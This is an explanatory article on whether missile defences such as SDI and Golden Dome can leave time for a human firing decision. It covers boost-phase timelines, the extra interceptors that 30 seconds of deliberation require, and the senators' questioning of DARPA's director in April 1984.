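# Removing the human from missile-defence decisions, and how Congress responded

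## What is the question about firing missile defences without a human decision?

A ballistic missile defence is a network of sensors, computers and weapons that tries to destroy nuclear missiles, or the warheads they carry, before the warheads reach their targets. An intercontinental missile would cover the 11,000 kilometres from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), and a defence gains most by hitting it in the first few. Within those few minutes, a person or a computer has to conclude that an attack is really under way and that the defence should fire. Since the 1980s, American officials, members of Congress and computer scientists have argued over whether a person can make that decision in time and, if not, whether a computer should be allowed to make it.

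The argument took its present shape with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as "Star Wars". In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a research effort to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States had until then relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack, and a 1972 treaty limited each superpower to a hundred ground-based defensive launchers. Reagan wanted a shield that would protect people. He announced it without consulting the cabinet or specialists in defence technology, according to Lakoff and York's *A Shield in Space?* (1989). Two expert studies followed, then a formal programme in January 1984 and a new SDI Organization under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson of the Air Force, according to Hildreth's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1987), a briefing for Congress. The plan had three layers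 of weapons, for the early, middle and last parts of a missile's flight, an Army historian wrote in The Eagle (2007). The Organization's aims were more modest than Reagan's. It never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield, according to *SDI* (1988), a long study by the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisers. Its proposed first phase consisted of hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small interceptor rockets, and thousands of larger rockets on the ground.

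### A missile's flight, and where a defence can hit it

The flight starts with the boost phase, in which the engines burn and lift the missile towards space. This takes three to five minutes for current intercontinental missiles. When the engines stop, a small guided stage separates and releases the warheads one by one, each on a course to its own target, together with any decoys. This post-boost phase can last from tens of seconds to tens of minutes, and many accounts count it as part of the midcourse phase. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes at altitudes of several hundred kilometres or more. In the terminal phase, they fall back into the atmosphere, and the warheads reach the ground in under a minute.

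A defence can try to intercept a missile in any of these phases, but each has a drawback. In the terminal phase, the air helps separate decoys from warheads, because light decoys slow down first and burn up. But so little time remains that the interceptors have to be very close to whatever they protect. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops these systems, calls this the least desirable phase to intercept a missile because it leaves little margin for error.

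Midcourse offers far more time. The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles works in this phase, using interceptors in Alaska and California to destroy warheads by colliding with them. But in space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead and may look much the same to infrared sensors and radar. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a Soviet attack with 1,000 to 2,000 missiles could release hundreds of thousands of decoys.

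Shooting early is therefore attractive. A missile in its boost phase rises fairly slowly, with a bright flame that infrared sensors easily detect. It also still carries all its warheads and decoys, so a defence gets "an extra payoff for each kill", as The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* put it in January 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a hypothetical attack by 1,000 missiles carrying 10,000 warheads. In that attack, a hit during boost would remove ten warheads on average, plus their decoys, while a hit in midcourse would remove one warhead at best. Computer simulations by SDI's contractors also indicated that, in the long run, a highly effective defence would have to stop a substantial share of the missiles before they released their warheads and decoys.

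Early interception poses two problems, distance and time. The interceptor has to start close to the missile, and the launch site may lie deep inside hostile territory, which is why planners keep returning to weapons in orbit. Satellites sweep past the launch site, so the defence needs a great many of them to have one in the right place at any moment. Even then, little time remains to decide whether to fire, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* notes of boost-phase defence in general.

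The other drawback of boost-phase interception, which gets less attention, is that the defence must fire before it can tell where the warheads will land. While the missiles' engines are still burning, an officer can know how many have launched and from where, but not what they are aimed at. Waiting to find out means losing the best chance to intercept them. CSIS's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency works almost exclusively on midcourse and terminal interception, although its charter covers all phases of flight.

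### From the sensor to the shot

Between the first sign of a launch and the firing of a weapon lies a chain of tasks that engineers call battle management. The Office of Technology Assessment set it out for an SDI-type defence in considerable detail, with invented examples. Reduced to five steps, it runs like this:

1. Detection. An infrared telescope on a high satellite picks up hot exhaust, and computers separate it from cloud and other background. In one simplified procedure from the study, a computer flags a launch when a bright enough source turns up in the same region on three scans in a row.
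2. Attack assessment. From the number, type and origin of the missiles, a person or a program judges whether the launches amount to an attack. Computers also check which interceptors are within reach.
3. Release decision. This is the permission to start firing. A higher authority may give it on the spot, or may have given it beforehand for certain conditions.
4. Weapon assignment. Computers match interceptors to targets (in the study's example, interceptors 7888 and 7930 go to booster 754) and send each one a flight plan.
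5. Firing. A satellite opens a launch tube, pushes the interceptor out and ignites it. Computers send course corrections on the way, and sensors check afterwards whether the target is gone.

Computers clearly have to do much of this work. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres per second towards a meeting point 2,000 kilometres away takes 250 seconds to get there, and in that time a coasting warhead travels about 1,750 kilometres. A computer therefore has to aim at a predicted point and keep correcting the prediction, perhaps for thousands of objects at once, which no officer could do by hand. The argument over removing the human is mostly about attack assessment and release.

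In the study's hypothetical example of a release decision, which was never a proposed policy, three or more missiles rise within one minute, and the computers then order the interceptors to launch as soon as the sensors detect a fourth. The rule is clear enough for any competent programmer to code. People would have chosen the numbers and approved the rule, but long before the event and without knowing what else was happening in the world when the fourth missile appeared. Much of the dispute is about whether that counts as a human decision.

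The Office of Technology Assessment found that designers were considering letting a person step in at four points. A person could put the defence on alert, release the weapons, switch the computers to a back-up procedure if something had obviously gone wrong, or choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase. The Office expected little from the last two. It thought such a defence would probably run almost completely automatically once someone had placed it on alert for battle. The last human decision that mattered could then come hours before the first enemy launch.

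Midcourse defence leaves more room for a human decision. In the Missile Defense Agency's outline of an interception today, radars track and classify the target, and then military operators decide how to respond. The launch command goes out if they judge the threat credible.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without their approval, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if the machine acts without any human involvement.

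At the release step, an officer in the loop reviews the assessment and must give permission before any interceptor is launched. With an officer on the loop, the computers start firing after the fourth missile and the officer can stop them. If the officer can't stop them, or can't do so in time to matter, the officer is out of the loop, even if formally assigned to supervise.

The Pentagon defines its own terms for this in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive that the White House has since ordered it to review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the two sets of terms. "In the loop" roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages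 targets itself while an operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon that nobody supervises would be an autonomous weapon.

These labels cause a lot of confusion because each describes only one step of the chain. The same defence can have a person in the loop for release but not for the individual shots. SDI would almost certainly have worked that way. It might have had to fire hundreds or thousands of interceptors within minutes, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no operator could authorise them one by one. Defense Department officials promised, according to The Christian Science Monitor, that a human would choose whether to switch the defence on. People's role after that was much less clear. An early system might have left them some of the weapon assignments, with computers taking those over later.

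A promise to keep "a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies at which step. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle the matter. They allow an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of target. An officer who authorises the defence to fire at forty missiles now rising from a known missile field has arguably selected a group, but this is much harder to argue if the officer authorises it to fire at anything that rises in the next half hour.

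In a defence this fast, a supervisor on the loop may struggle to tell that something is wrong in time to veto it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a person would probably notice only a gross malfunction, such as interceptors flying off in obviously wrong directions. If the system fired a well-aimed salvo at a harmless rocket, it would appear to be working correctly.

### Shooting at missiles and shooting back

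When sensors report a missile attack, a government faces at least two separate decisions. It can fire a defence against the missiles in flight, and it can launch nuclear weapons at the country that seems to have sent them. Launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed is called launching on warning. Public debate tends to treat the two decisions as a single "button", partly because both can start from the same satellite data in the same few minutes, but the consequences of a mistake are very different.

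Retaliation against an attack that never happened would be an unprovoked nuclear strike. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, and a strike on a Russian or Chinese city would be no less deadly. Nobody could recall the missiles, and the country under attack would have strong reason to retaliate. Waiting too long would also be a serious mistake, but a less final one, because submarines at sea would still have their missiles after the first warheads landed.

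For a defence, by contrast, firing too late is a greater danger than firing by mistake. Interceptors of the kind planned for SDI's first phase carry no nuclear charge and destroy their targets by collision, so if they are launched on a false signal, they hit nothing. Hesitation can use up the whole boost phase, when one hit can stop ten warheads. The risk of losing cities outweighs the waste of some rockets, which is the best argument for automating defensive fire, and a strong one.

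Satellite launches and missile tests produce bright flames like those of a missile attack, so a mistaken salvo might hit something real, possibly with a crew aboard. It would also use up interceptors, leaving a gap that an opponent could try to create on purpose with a few cheap launches. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that most weapons that can hit missiles can also hit satellites. A government that suddenly lost satellites in a crisis might well take it for the start of a war. SDI research also included an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, so firing it by mistake would mean a nuclear detonation in space. Faster firing helps only if the defence works, and the American Physical Society's panel found that no system developed so far had been shown to be effective against realistic intercontinental missile threats.

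A mistaken defensive shot is therefore much less dangerous than mistaken retaliation, but it can still kill people, and in a bad enough crisis it could help cause such retaliation. People who agree on the physics disagree about how much human control these risks justify, because that is a matter of judgement.

When a missile defence has to fire within minutes of a launch, must a person make the decision at the time, with enough information and enough seconds to refuse, or may a computer act on rules that people approved in advance? Senators pressed officials on this in April 1984, and late in 1987 Congress required by law that humans initiate the firing. The question is practical again because of Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that the order calls for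 large numbers of interceptors in space that can hit missiles during boost.

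## How many seconds does a missile defence leave for a human decision?

SDI planning left the commander 28 seconds to decide whether to switch the defence on. The Christian Science Monitor reported in January 1988 that an SDI timeline had the interceptors leaving their satellites about 58 seconds after the attacking missiles left their silos. American sensors would take about 30 of those seconds to register the attack.

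In those 28 seconds, people and computers had to conclude that an attack was really taking place, using satellite data that would probably be "less than definitive". They also had to assign targets to a large number of weapons and order them to fire, which left less time for thinking. The interceptors would then need two minutes or more to reach their targets, whose engines would burn for about five minutes at most.

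General Abrahamson, who ran the programme, gave a longer estimate in a letter to Senator Dale Bumpers. He thought boost-phase performance would suffer only slightly if someone made the engagement decision between 40 and 100 seconds after launch. If detection takes 30 seconds, that leaves 10 to 70 seconds to decide. Abrahamson was assuring Bumpers that an amendment requiring human control did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans, so he had some incentive to be optimistic. Whether his estimate holds depends mostly on how long the attacking missile burns.

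### The time budget

The calculation is a subtraction. A boost-phase interceptor has to arrive before the engines stop, so, counting from the missile's launch:

latest decision time = burn time − interceptor flight time

Nobody can decide anything until the sensors have picked up the missile, so:

decision window = latest decision time − detection time

The table below shows the result for three burn times, assuming SDI's 30 seconds for detection and its minimum of 120 seconds for the interceptor's flight. The last column replaces the interceptor with a laser, whose beam arrives almost instantly.

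| Burn time | Latest decision | Decision window | Window with a laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 180 s after launch | 150 s | 270 s |
| 180 s | 60 s after launch | 30 s | 150 s |
| 100 s | 20 s before launch | none | 70 s |

With a rocket interceptor, the window closes completely once the burn time falls to 150 seconds.

The 300-second case leaves 150 seconds for a decision, more than five times the 28 seconds in the SDI timeline. The SDI timeline probably allowed less time so that more interceptors could reach the missiles. Two minutes was the shortest flight, for interceptors that happened to be close by, and firing at 58 seconds would let others come from further away. Firing early also covers faster missiles. An interceptor that leaves at 58 seconds and flies for 120 arrives at 178, just in time for a missile that burns for three minutes. Planners therefore chose the 28 seconds according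 to how much of the defence they wanted to use and against which missiles. A commander facing only slow missiles could have taken longer to decide, but fewer interceptors could then have reached them in time.

By the same arithmetic, Abrahamson's estimate assumed that the target would still be burning at 220 seconds, when an interceptor would arrive after a decision at 100 seconds and a 120-second flight. The Soviet Union's largest missile, the SS-18, would have burned long enough. Stein and colleagues estimated its burn at 245 to 264 seconds, based on a Russian space rocket that uses the same two lower stages. But the smaller, road-mobile SS-25 burned solid fuel for only about 186 seconds, which leaves 36 seconds for the decision.

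### Faster missiles and faster weapons

Solid fuel burns faster than liquid, and designers can make it burn faster still. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin argued that, by accepting a lighter payload, an opponent could build single-warhead missiles that burn out in 100 seconds. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) reports that Defense Department studies have since concluded that long-range missiles could burn out in under a minute if their owners worried about boost-phase defences.

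A missile doesn't have to use its whole burn to reach its target. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, notes that one launched from Russia's nearest base could hit Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. With a two-minute interceptor flight, the window closes at exactly 150 seconds.

For the 100-second missile, the formula requires a decision 20 seconds before the missile is launched. In 1982 the private group High Frontier proposed a shield that would also have required a decision before launch. The shield, much like SDI's planned first phase, would have fired its space-based interceptors before the Soviet missiles left the ground, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Someone would have had to order that on a prediction, since there would have been no missile in flight for a sensor to detect.

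Waiting until after burnout to hit the small stage that releases the warheads gains some time against older missiles with many warheads. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took 100 seconds after burnout as the longest useful delay, and noted that most missiles start releasing objects well before then. Wright allows 30 seconds or less for modern missiles. Some can release everything while the last stage is still burning, which leaves no extra time. The Office of Technology Assessment also pointed out that interceptors meant to hit the small stage would have to launch while the missile's engines were still burning, so the order to fire could not wait for burnout.

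Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, a laser leaves about 70 seconds for a human decision between detection and burnout, while a rocket interceptor leaves none. Because a faster weapon leaves more time to decide, the case for automatic release is weaker for a laser defence than for a slow rocket.

The gain is smaller in a large attack, though. The Pentagon's *Defensive Technologies Study* (1984) explained that one type of laser studied for SDI has to stay on its target until it burns a hole through it or heats the whole missile to a damaging temperature. A laser that hits targets one at a time loses shots for every second someone spends deciding. SDI's proposed first phase had no lasers in any case. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even with more money, the research might not establish whether such weapons were feasible until the mid-to-late 1990s, and that they could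 be deployed in 2005 at the earliest.

### What thirty seconds costs today

More recent studies separate working out where the missile is going from deciding whether to shoot at it, which the 1988 timeline treated as one step. Wright, a physicist at MIT, divides up the three-minute burn of a modern solid-fuel missile. Warning satellites can't reliably detect the missile for the first 30 seconds, until it has climbed to about 7 kilometres. Computers then need about 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet it, so the earliest the defence could sensibly fire is at 45 seconds. If a person then takes 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor leaves at 75 seconds. It must hit the missile about five seconds before burnout to make the warhead fall short, so it has 100 seconds to fly.

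Detection, interceptor flight and the last five seconds take up 135 of the 180 seconds, and a faster computer cannot shorten them. Cloud cover delays detection, and rocket performance limits the flight. Automation can remove only the 30 seconds allowed for the human decision and perhaps a little of the tracking time.

On these figures, removing the person helps only against a narrow range of missiles. Suppose the interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive. A fully automatic defence fires at 45 seconds and hits at 165, so with the five-second margin it works against solid-fuel missiles that burn for at least 170 seconds. Giving a person 30 seconds to decide raises that minimum to 200 seconds. Removing the person therefore makes a difference only if the missile burns for at least 170 seconds but less than 200, a range as wide as the time allowed for the decision.

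Unfortunately, current solid-fuel missiles fall within that band. Wright puts the burn time of American and Russian ones at about three minutes, and experts believe China's are similar. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 seems to burn for about 170 seconds. An opponent can leave the band by building faster-burning missiles, and the defender can shift it by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that the nearest one has a shorter distance to fly.

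Time to decide therefore has a price in interceptors, and the American Physical Society has estimated it. Its panel compared a defence that fires as soon as the computers have a meeting point with one that allows 30 seconds for a decision:

| North Korean attack | Interceptors in orbit, no decision time | Interceptors in orbit, 30 s to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, 289 s burn) | 400 | 500 |
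| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel, about 170 s burn) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Allowing time for a human decision increases the number of interceptors needed by between a quarter and a little over a third against the slow missile, and more than doubles it against the fast one, the Hwasong-18. The panel assumed that the last useful hit on the Hwasong-18 comes at 165 seconds, which leaves the interceptor 120 seconds to fly if nobody deliberates and 90 if somebody does. Losing those 30 seconds cuts each interceptor's reach by at least a quarter, and by more when its acceleration time is included. The area an interceptor can cover is proportional to the square of its reach, so the interceptors must be closer together in both directions.

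All these estimates are favourable to the defence, because the panel assumed that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and it left Alaska and the northernmost cities undefended. Lamb, who chaired the panel, has since given slightly higher figures for defending the continental United States, 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 against ten, again with 30 seconds to assess the situation.

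A defence can use faster interceptors instead of more of them, but faster ones are heavy. Wright considered 2,000 satellites spread evenly over 20 orbits. To cover its share of the sky, each satellite needs a mass of about 855 kilograms if the interceptor fires at 45 seconds, and about 2,490 kilograms, nearly three times as much, if the defence allows 30 seconds for a decision. About 70 percent of the difference is rocket and fuel, and the rest is the heavier housing that protects and powers the interceptor in orbit.

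The 30 seconds allowed for a decision provide information as well as time to think. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile covers less than 10 kilometres, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has covered about 70 kilometres and dropped its first stage, which confirms whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which has proposed an orbital defence called Brilliant Swarms, appeared to argue in 2025 that tracking with artificial intelligence would allow very early shots. Wright doubts that such early shots would help much. An interceptor that leaves early flies towards a poorly known meeting point and needs extra fuel to correct its course, and it may be wasted on a rocket that threatens nobody. The American Physical Society's panel was slightly more open to the idea. It thought that better sensors and machine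 learning might gain some time, but nobody had yet worked out how much.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2026 that a missile defence system broadly like the Golden Dome President Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The design has 7,800 interceptors in space to deal with ten missiles, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, and how quickly they can launch is one of the main factors in that number. The CBO did not state what launch delay it had assumed. Stein and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and concluded that the delay was around 15 seconds from the missile's launch to the interceptor's, including detection. They call this "functionally no decision time" and warn that such a system might shoot at peaceful space launches or research rockets. If they are right, the CBO's estimate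 is for a system that leaves no time for a person to intervene, and one that did would cost considerably more.

### Which parts happen in milliseconds

Some steps in missile defence, though not all, happen too fast for any human. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that light from a target 2,000 kilometres away and a laser beam fired in reply would take 13 milliseconds to make the round trip. A warhead moves about 91 metres in that time, so even a laser has to be aimed slightly ahead of it. Homing is also too fast for a human, and nobody proposes that a person should steer the interceptor. In the last seconds before a collision, it has to swerve after a missile that is still accelerating, and the American Physical Society's panel assumed that it would respond to each new measurement in less than a tenth of a second.

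Tracking and weapon assignment take longer than the light takes to travel, but they are also jobs for machines. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the order to fire to come 5 to 10 seconds after an observation, once computers had processed the signal and updated the target's track. Most of the steps in that interval take a fraction of a second, and the computers have to repeat them for every missile in the attack.

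Unlike guidance, the release decision is a single yes or no for the whole defence. Even the SDI timeline, the most hurried version, allowed 28 seconds for it, thousands of times longer than the laser's delay. That may well be too short for a person, but the argument has to rest on what people can do in half a minute, not on the speed of the guidance loop.

In *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3*, a 1988 review for the SDI Organization, Balko, Albini and colleagues made much the same distinction. They wrote that people would control the defence at several levels, for different purposes and on very different time scales. They thought it might be wise to replace the person with an algorithm for some well-defined tasks, but they still expected the president and the secretary of defense to make timely decisions covering the whole system.

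### The later phases

In the midcourse phase, the same subtraction leaves a person minutes to decide, enough to ask a question and hear the answer. Suppose a missile burns for three minutes, its warheads coast for 20, and a ground-based interceptor needs ten minutes to reach one of them. The last moment to fire is then 13 minutes after launch, which leaves more than 12 minutes after detection. The real figure varies with geography, and radars need some of that time to sort warheads from decoys. There is also a reason to fire early, since the defence may then get a second try if the first interceptor misses.

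The terminal phase is the shortest, at about 30 seconds according to Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*. There is still time for a human decision, because the missile has already been in flight for about half an hour. A commander can authorise the use of terminal interceptors long before the first warhead comes down, and computers can handle the last seconds. The boost phase is harder because it is short and comes first, so a commander has only those few minutes to decide. Terminal defence against a missile fired from a ship off the American coast would have some of the same problem, since there would be far less warning.

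### From speed to automation

The argument that such a defence has to fire by itself usually appears in a sentence or two. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The defence has to hit missiles in their boost phase, because afterwards there are too many warheads and decoys.
2. Detection, tracking and interceptor flight leave a few tens of seconds for the decision, or less.
3. Nobody can responsibly judge in that time whether an attack is real.
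4. Nobody can make the decision before the launch.
5. So a computer has to make it.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a missed interception is worse than a mistaken one, so the defence should fire in doubtful cases. Someone who thinks a mistaken interception is worse could accept all four premises and still conclude that the country shouldn't build the defence.

In 1988, both sides were close to guessing about what a person can judge in half a minute. Dale Seastrom, who managed SDI work at Ford Aerospace, told The Christian Science Monitor that to his knowledge "virtually no work" had been done on how anyone would control the system. His company was building a prototype control centre partly to find out whether a human could switch the defence on in time for boost-phase interception. Balko and colleagues found that contractors kept stressing the operator's central role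 in their designs, but that nobody had studied that role rigorously. The best evidence now comes from the crews of real warning and defence systems.

SDI's supporters concentrated on reducing what the person had to do. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) proposed that people should order the battle to begin, while many small computers in orbit and on the ground handled targets and timing. "Man will make the final engagement decision," Abrahamson wrote to Bumpers. This is a good answer to the objection that people can't keep up with thousands of targets, but it doesn't give them more time, because the 28 seconds were already the allowance for that one decision.

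Pentagon officials also said that in most scenarios the commander would see days or weeks of signs beforehand, such as rising political tension or troop movements, and that a complete surprise was highly unlikely. Such warning would put the right people at their consoles, with the defence on alert and the possible orders rehearsed. But they would know only that an attack was plausible, and would still have seconds to judge whether the flames they had detected came from an attack. Tension makes a real attack more likely, but it also makes a missile test easier to mistake for one. Supporters of limited defences have long cited the accidental or unauthorised launch of a few missiles, which would come without a preceding crisis or any warning to the people on duty.

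A president can authorise the commander of the defence in advance to fire without calling the White House. Officials told The Christian Science Monitor that this might happen in periods of high tension, whatever its legal status. Doing so saves the time needed to find and brief the president, but the commander still has only 28 seconds to decide. In peacetime, when there would be the least warning, politicians might have to give the go-ahead themselves, which would be the slowest chain of command. SDI researchers weren't sure how that would work.

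The other arrangement is to authorise a rule in advance, such as the Office of Technology Assessment's example of firing when a fourth missile rises. This removes the timing problem, because nobody has to act after the launch. But it hardly seems an alternative to automation, since the computer determines whether the conditions hold and the person who approved them may not know that a launch has happened.

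One can also reject the claim about seconds, since a government can gain decision time by buying more interceptors. The American Physical Society's estimates suggest that an extra 30 seconds would cost relatively little against a few slow liquid-fuel missiles, so the need for speed is a weak argument for automating a defence aimed only at North Korea's older missiles. Against a salvo of modern solid-fuel missiles, the same 30 seconds would require 20,000 more interceptors, which would create strong pressure to remove the human from the decision.

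The remaining option is to give up boost-phase interception and rely on the midcourse and terminal phases. That would largely remove the time pressure, at least for missiles fired from another continent, but also the extra benefit of an early hit. Cost may settle the question before any debate about human control does. The Congressional Budget Office attributes about 60 percent of its $1.2 trillion cost estimate to space-based interceptors. The Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototypes, MeriTalk reported in May 2026, but has not committed to deploying them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told lawmakers that spring: "If we cannot do it affordably, we will not go into production."

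## What did officials tell the Senate in April 1984?

Six months before the hearing, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had predicted that a defence against nuclear missiles would need such fast reactions that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". DARPA, which pays universities and companies to do high-risk research for the armed forces, gave the subject two sentences in *Strategic Computing*, a plan for military artificial intelligence dated 28 October 1983. The second sentence said that the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

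DARPA called "almost complete reliance" on computers likely, but it didn't specify which tasks they would take over. The phrase could describe a defence in which an officer gives a single order to start firing and computers do everything after that, or one in which nobody gives any order. In April 1984 two senators tried to find out which of these the administration had in mind.

### The Strategic Computing plan

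Strategic Computing was a programme to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason about problems. DARPA expected it to cost about $600 million in its first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. DARPA chose three military applications to guide the research: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

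DARPA raised missile defence, which was not one of the three, in a chapter on why the armed forces needed smarter machines. It presented missile defence as an extreme case of a problem that already worried commanders, who were unsure what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. The two sentences include no timeline or calculation, so they are better read as an informed expectation than as an engineering finding.

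The same chapter gives an example of how inflexible computers fail. In a recent conflict, one side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same radar and found a way to defeat it. Four aircraft approached in a tight group and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them. The solution was logically simple, but the crews in the field had no way to program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and fly it out, which took several days even though they rushed.

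DARPA concluded that the military needed much more adaptable computers. Until it had them, commanders would often have to rely on people alone when something unpredictable happened. Missile defence didn't fit this approach because, by DARPA's account, it was too fast for people and also unpredictable in ways that computers of the day handled badly. A missile attack would be over long before anyone could fly out new software.

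DARPA hoped that research would remove this conflict, partly through expert systems, which are programs that store human specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. That approach works best where specialists have long experience, but nobody had ever defended a country against a nuclear missile attack.

Some senior engineers doubted that artificial intelligence was ready even for the programme's chosen applications. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, describes a generally favourable review that the Defense Science Board delivered in December 1984, from which two panel members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". Robert Everett, who had helped develop the SAGE air-defence system, wanted the military to understand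 its problems better before it bought more computing power. They objected to the programme as a whole, but had little effect on it because Congress had approved the money a year earlier.

### How it differed from SDI

Strategic Computing and SDI were separate programmes, although some critics suspected that the first was a front for the second. SDI had a single mission, missile defence, and the administration gathered existing research on it from across the government, including DARPA's, into the SDI Organization. According to Roland and Shiman, that research came to $1.6 billion, and officials added $400 million of new money so that the total would pass $2 billion and match Reagan's rhetoric. Strategic Computing was much smaller and stayed at DARPA. It aimed to develop general technology that the military could use in a tank or a cockpit, or possibly in a missile defence system built by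 others.

But Robert Cooper worked on both programmes. He had directed DARPA since 1981 and was also an assistant secretary of defense. He promoted Strategic Computing to Congress and helped to assemble SDI.

Before April 1984, members of Congress had mostly worried that the United States would have too little machine intelligence. Japan had announced the Fifth Generation, an ambitious computing programme, in 1981, and many in Washington expected it to hurt American computer firms as Japanese carmakers had hurt Detroit. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, urged Cooper to spend "a substantially higher" amount than the $50 million he was requesting. Cooper had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind, but he later admitted that he used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The funding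 was approved in December 1983.

Pentagon officials also described the human role in softer terms than the October plan. In March 1984 the trade paper Electronic News covered their request to raise the programme's budget to $95 million. The article, reposted online by Newman (1984) as *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, reported that officials told Congress "men and computers will operate as collaborators" in controlling weapons. That may have been a fair description of the pilot's assistant, but it is harder to reconcile with a missile defence that relies almost completely on automation.

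### The hearing on 25 April

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took up missile defence through its work on arms control in space. One of its subcommittees held hearings on space weapons in late 1982 and early 1983. The subcommittee's chairman, Larry Pressler, then asked the Office of Technology Assessment to run a workshop on anti-satellite weapons, which engineers, diplomats and military experts attended in January 1984. The full committee considered satellites and missile defence together at its hearing on 25 April, published as *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1984).

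Much of the public argument that spring was about whether Reagan's missile shield could work. Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*, published about a year after the president's speech, reported that two Pentagon commissions had endorsed the idea and that a nine-member group from the Union of Concerned Scientists had just rejected it. Two Democrats on the committee, Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware, raised a problem that would exist even if the technology worked perfectly.

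Cooper appeared with other administration witnesses. According to Roland and Shiman, the senators worried about an autonomous system with the power to act against an apparent Soviet attack while the missiles' engines were still burning. They asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire its weapons in space, whether anyone could realistically notify the president in that time, and whether the president could then make an informed decision.

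Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. He grew increasingly irritated as the senators kept pressing. He called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him of something: "I don't want the program in the hands of a man like you."

Biden meant SDI, which was an odd target for that remark because responsibility for SDI was passing from Cooper to General Abrahamson's organization. Roland and Shiman, who are otherwise fairly sympathetic to Cooper, judge that he raised more concerns than he calmed. It's hard to disagree, because when two senators asked him about the president's role in starting a battle in space, he answered by insulting them.

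### Was the question hypothetical?

Cooper was right in one sense, because SDI had no design in April 1984. The Pentagon's *Defensive Technologies Study*, published the same month, described the work as an investigation into whether new technology could counter ballistic missiles at all. Without a design, nobody could give a single figure for the time available to decide, which could be several minutes or none, depending on the weapon and the target.

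Cooper, an engineer who had worked on missile defence and laser weapons, could have told the senators that. A rough range, with an explanation of what it depended on, would have been an honest answer. Abrahamson later gave Senator Bumpers such a range when Bumpers raised the issue of human control.

Cooper called the question hypothetical, but in October his own agency had predicted almost complete reliance on automation. If DARPA knew enough to publish that prediction, its director knew enough to discuss what it would mean for the president.

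The other problem is that the research stage is the best time to ask about human approval. If nobody requires it until the design is finished, the designers may already have given up the time a person would need to decide, for example by choosing a slower and cheaper interceptor. Cooper had good reason not to promise a number of seconds before there was a design, but the lack of one didn't excuse him from telling the committee whether the administration meant to require a human decision.

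Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger made a better case for the administration six days later. In a speech covered by Reuters (1984), he warned that opponents of the programme, including the Democratic presidential candidate Walter Mondale, could foreclose a decision that should belong to future presidents. On this view, research keeps open the choice to build a defence without committing anyone to it. But Tsongas and Biden were asking about the choice to fire it, which a president who bought a fully automatic system would have given up.

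The senators showed only that a senior official responsible for much of the underlying research would not tell them how long a decision could take or what part the president would play in it, not that anyone planned to leave the president out. In Roland and Shiman's account, neither senator quotes the October plan, which would have been their best evidence.

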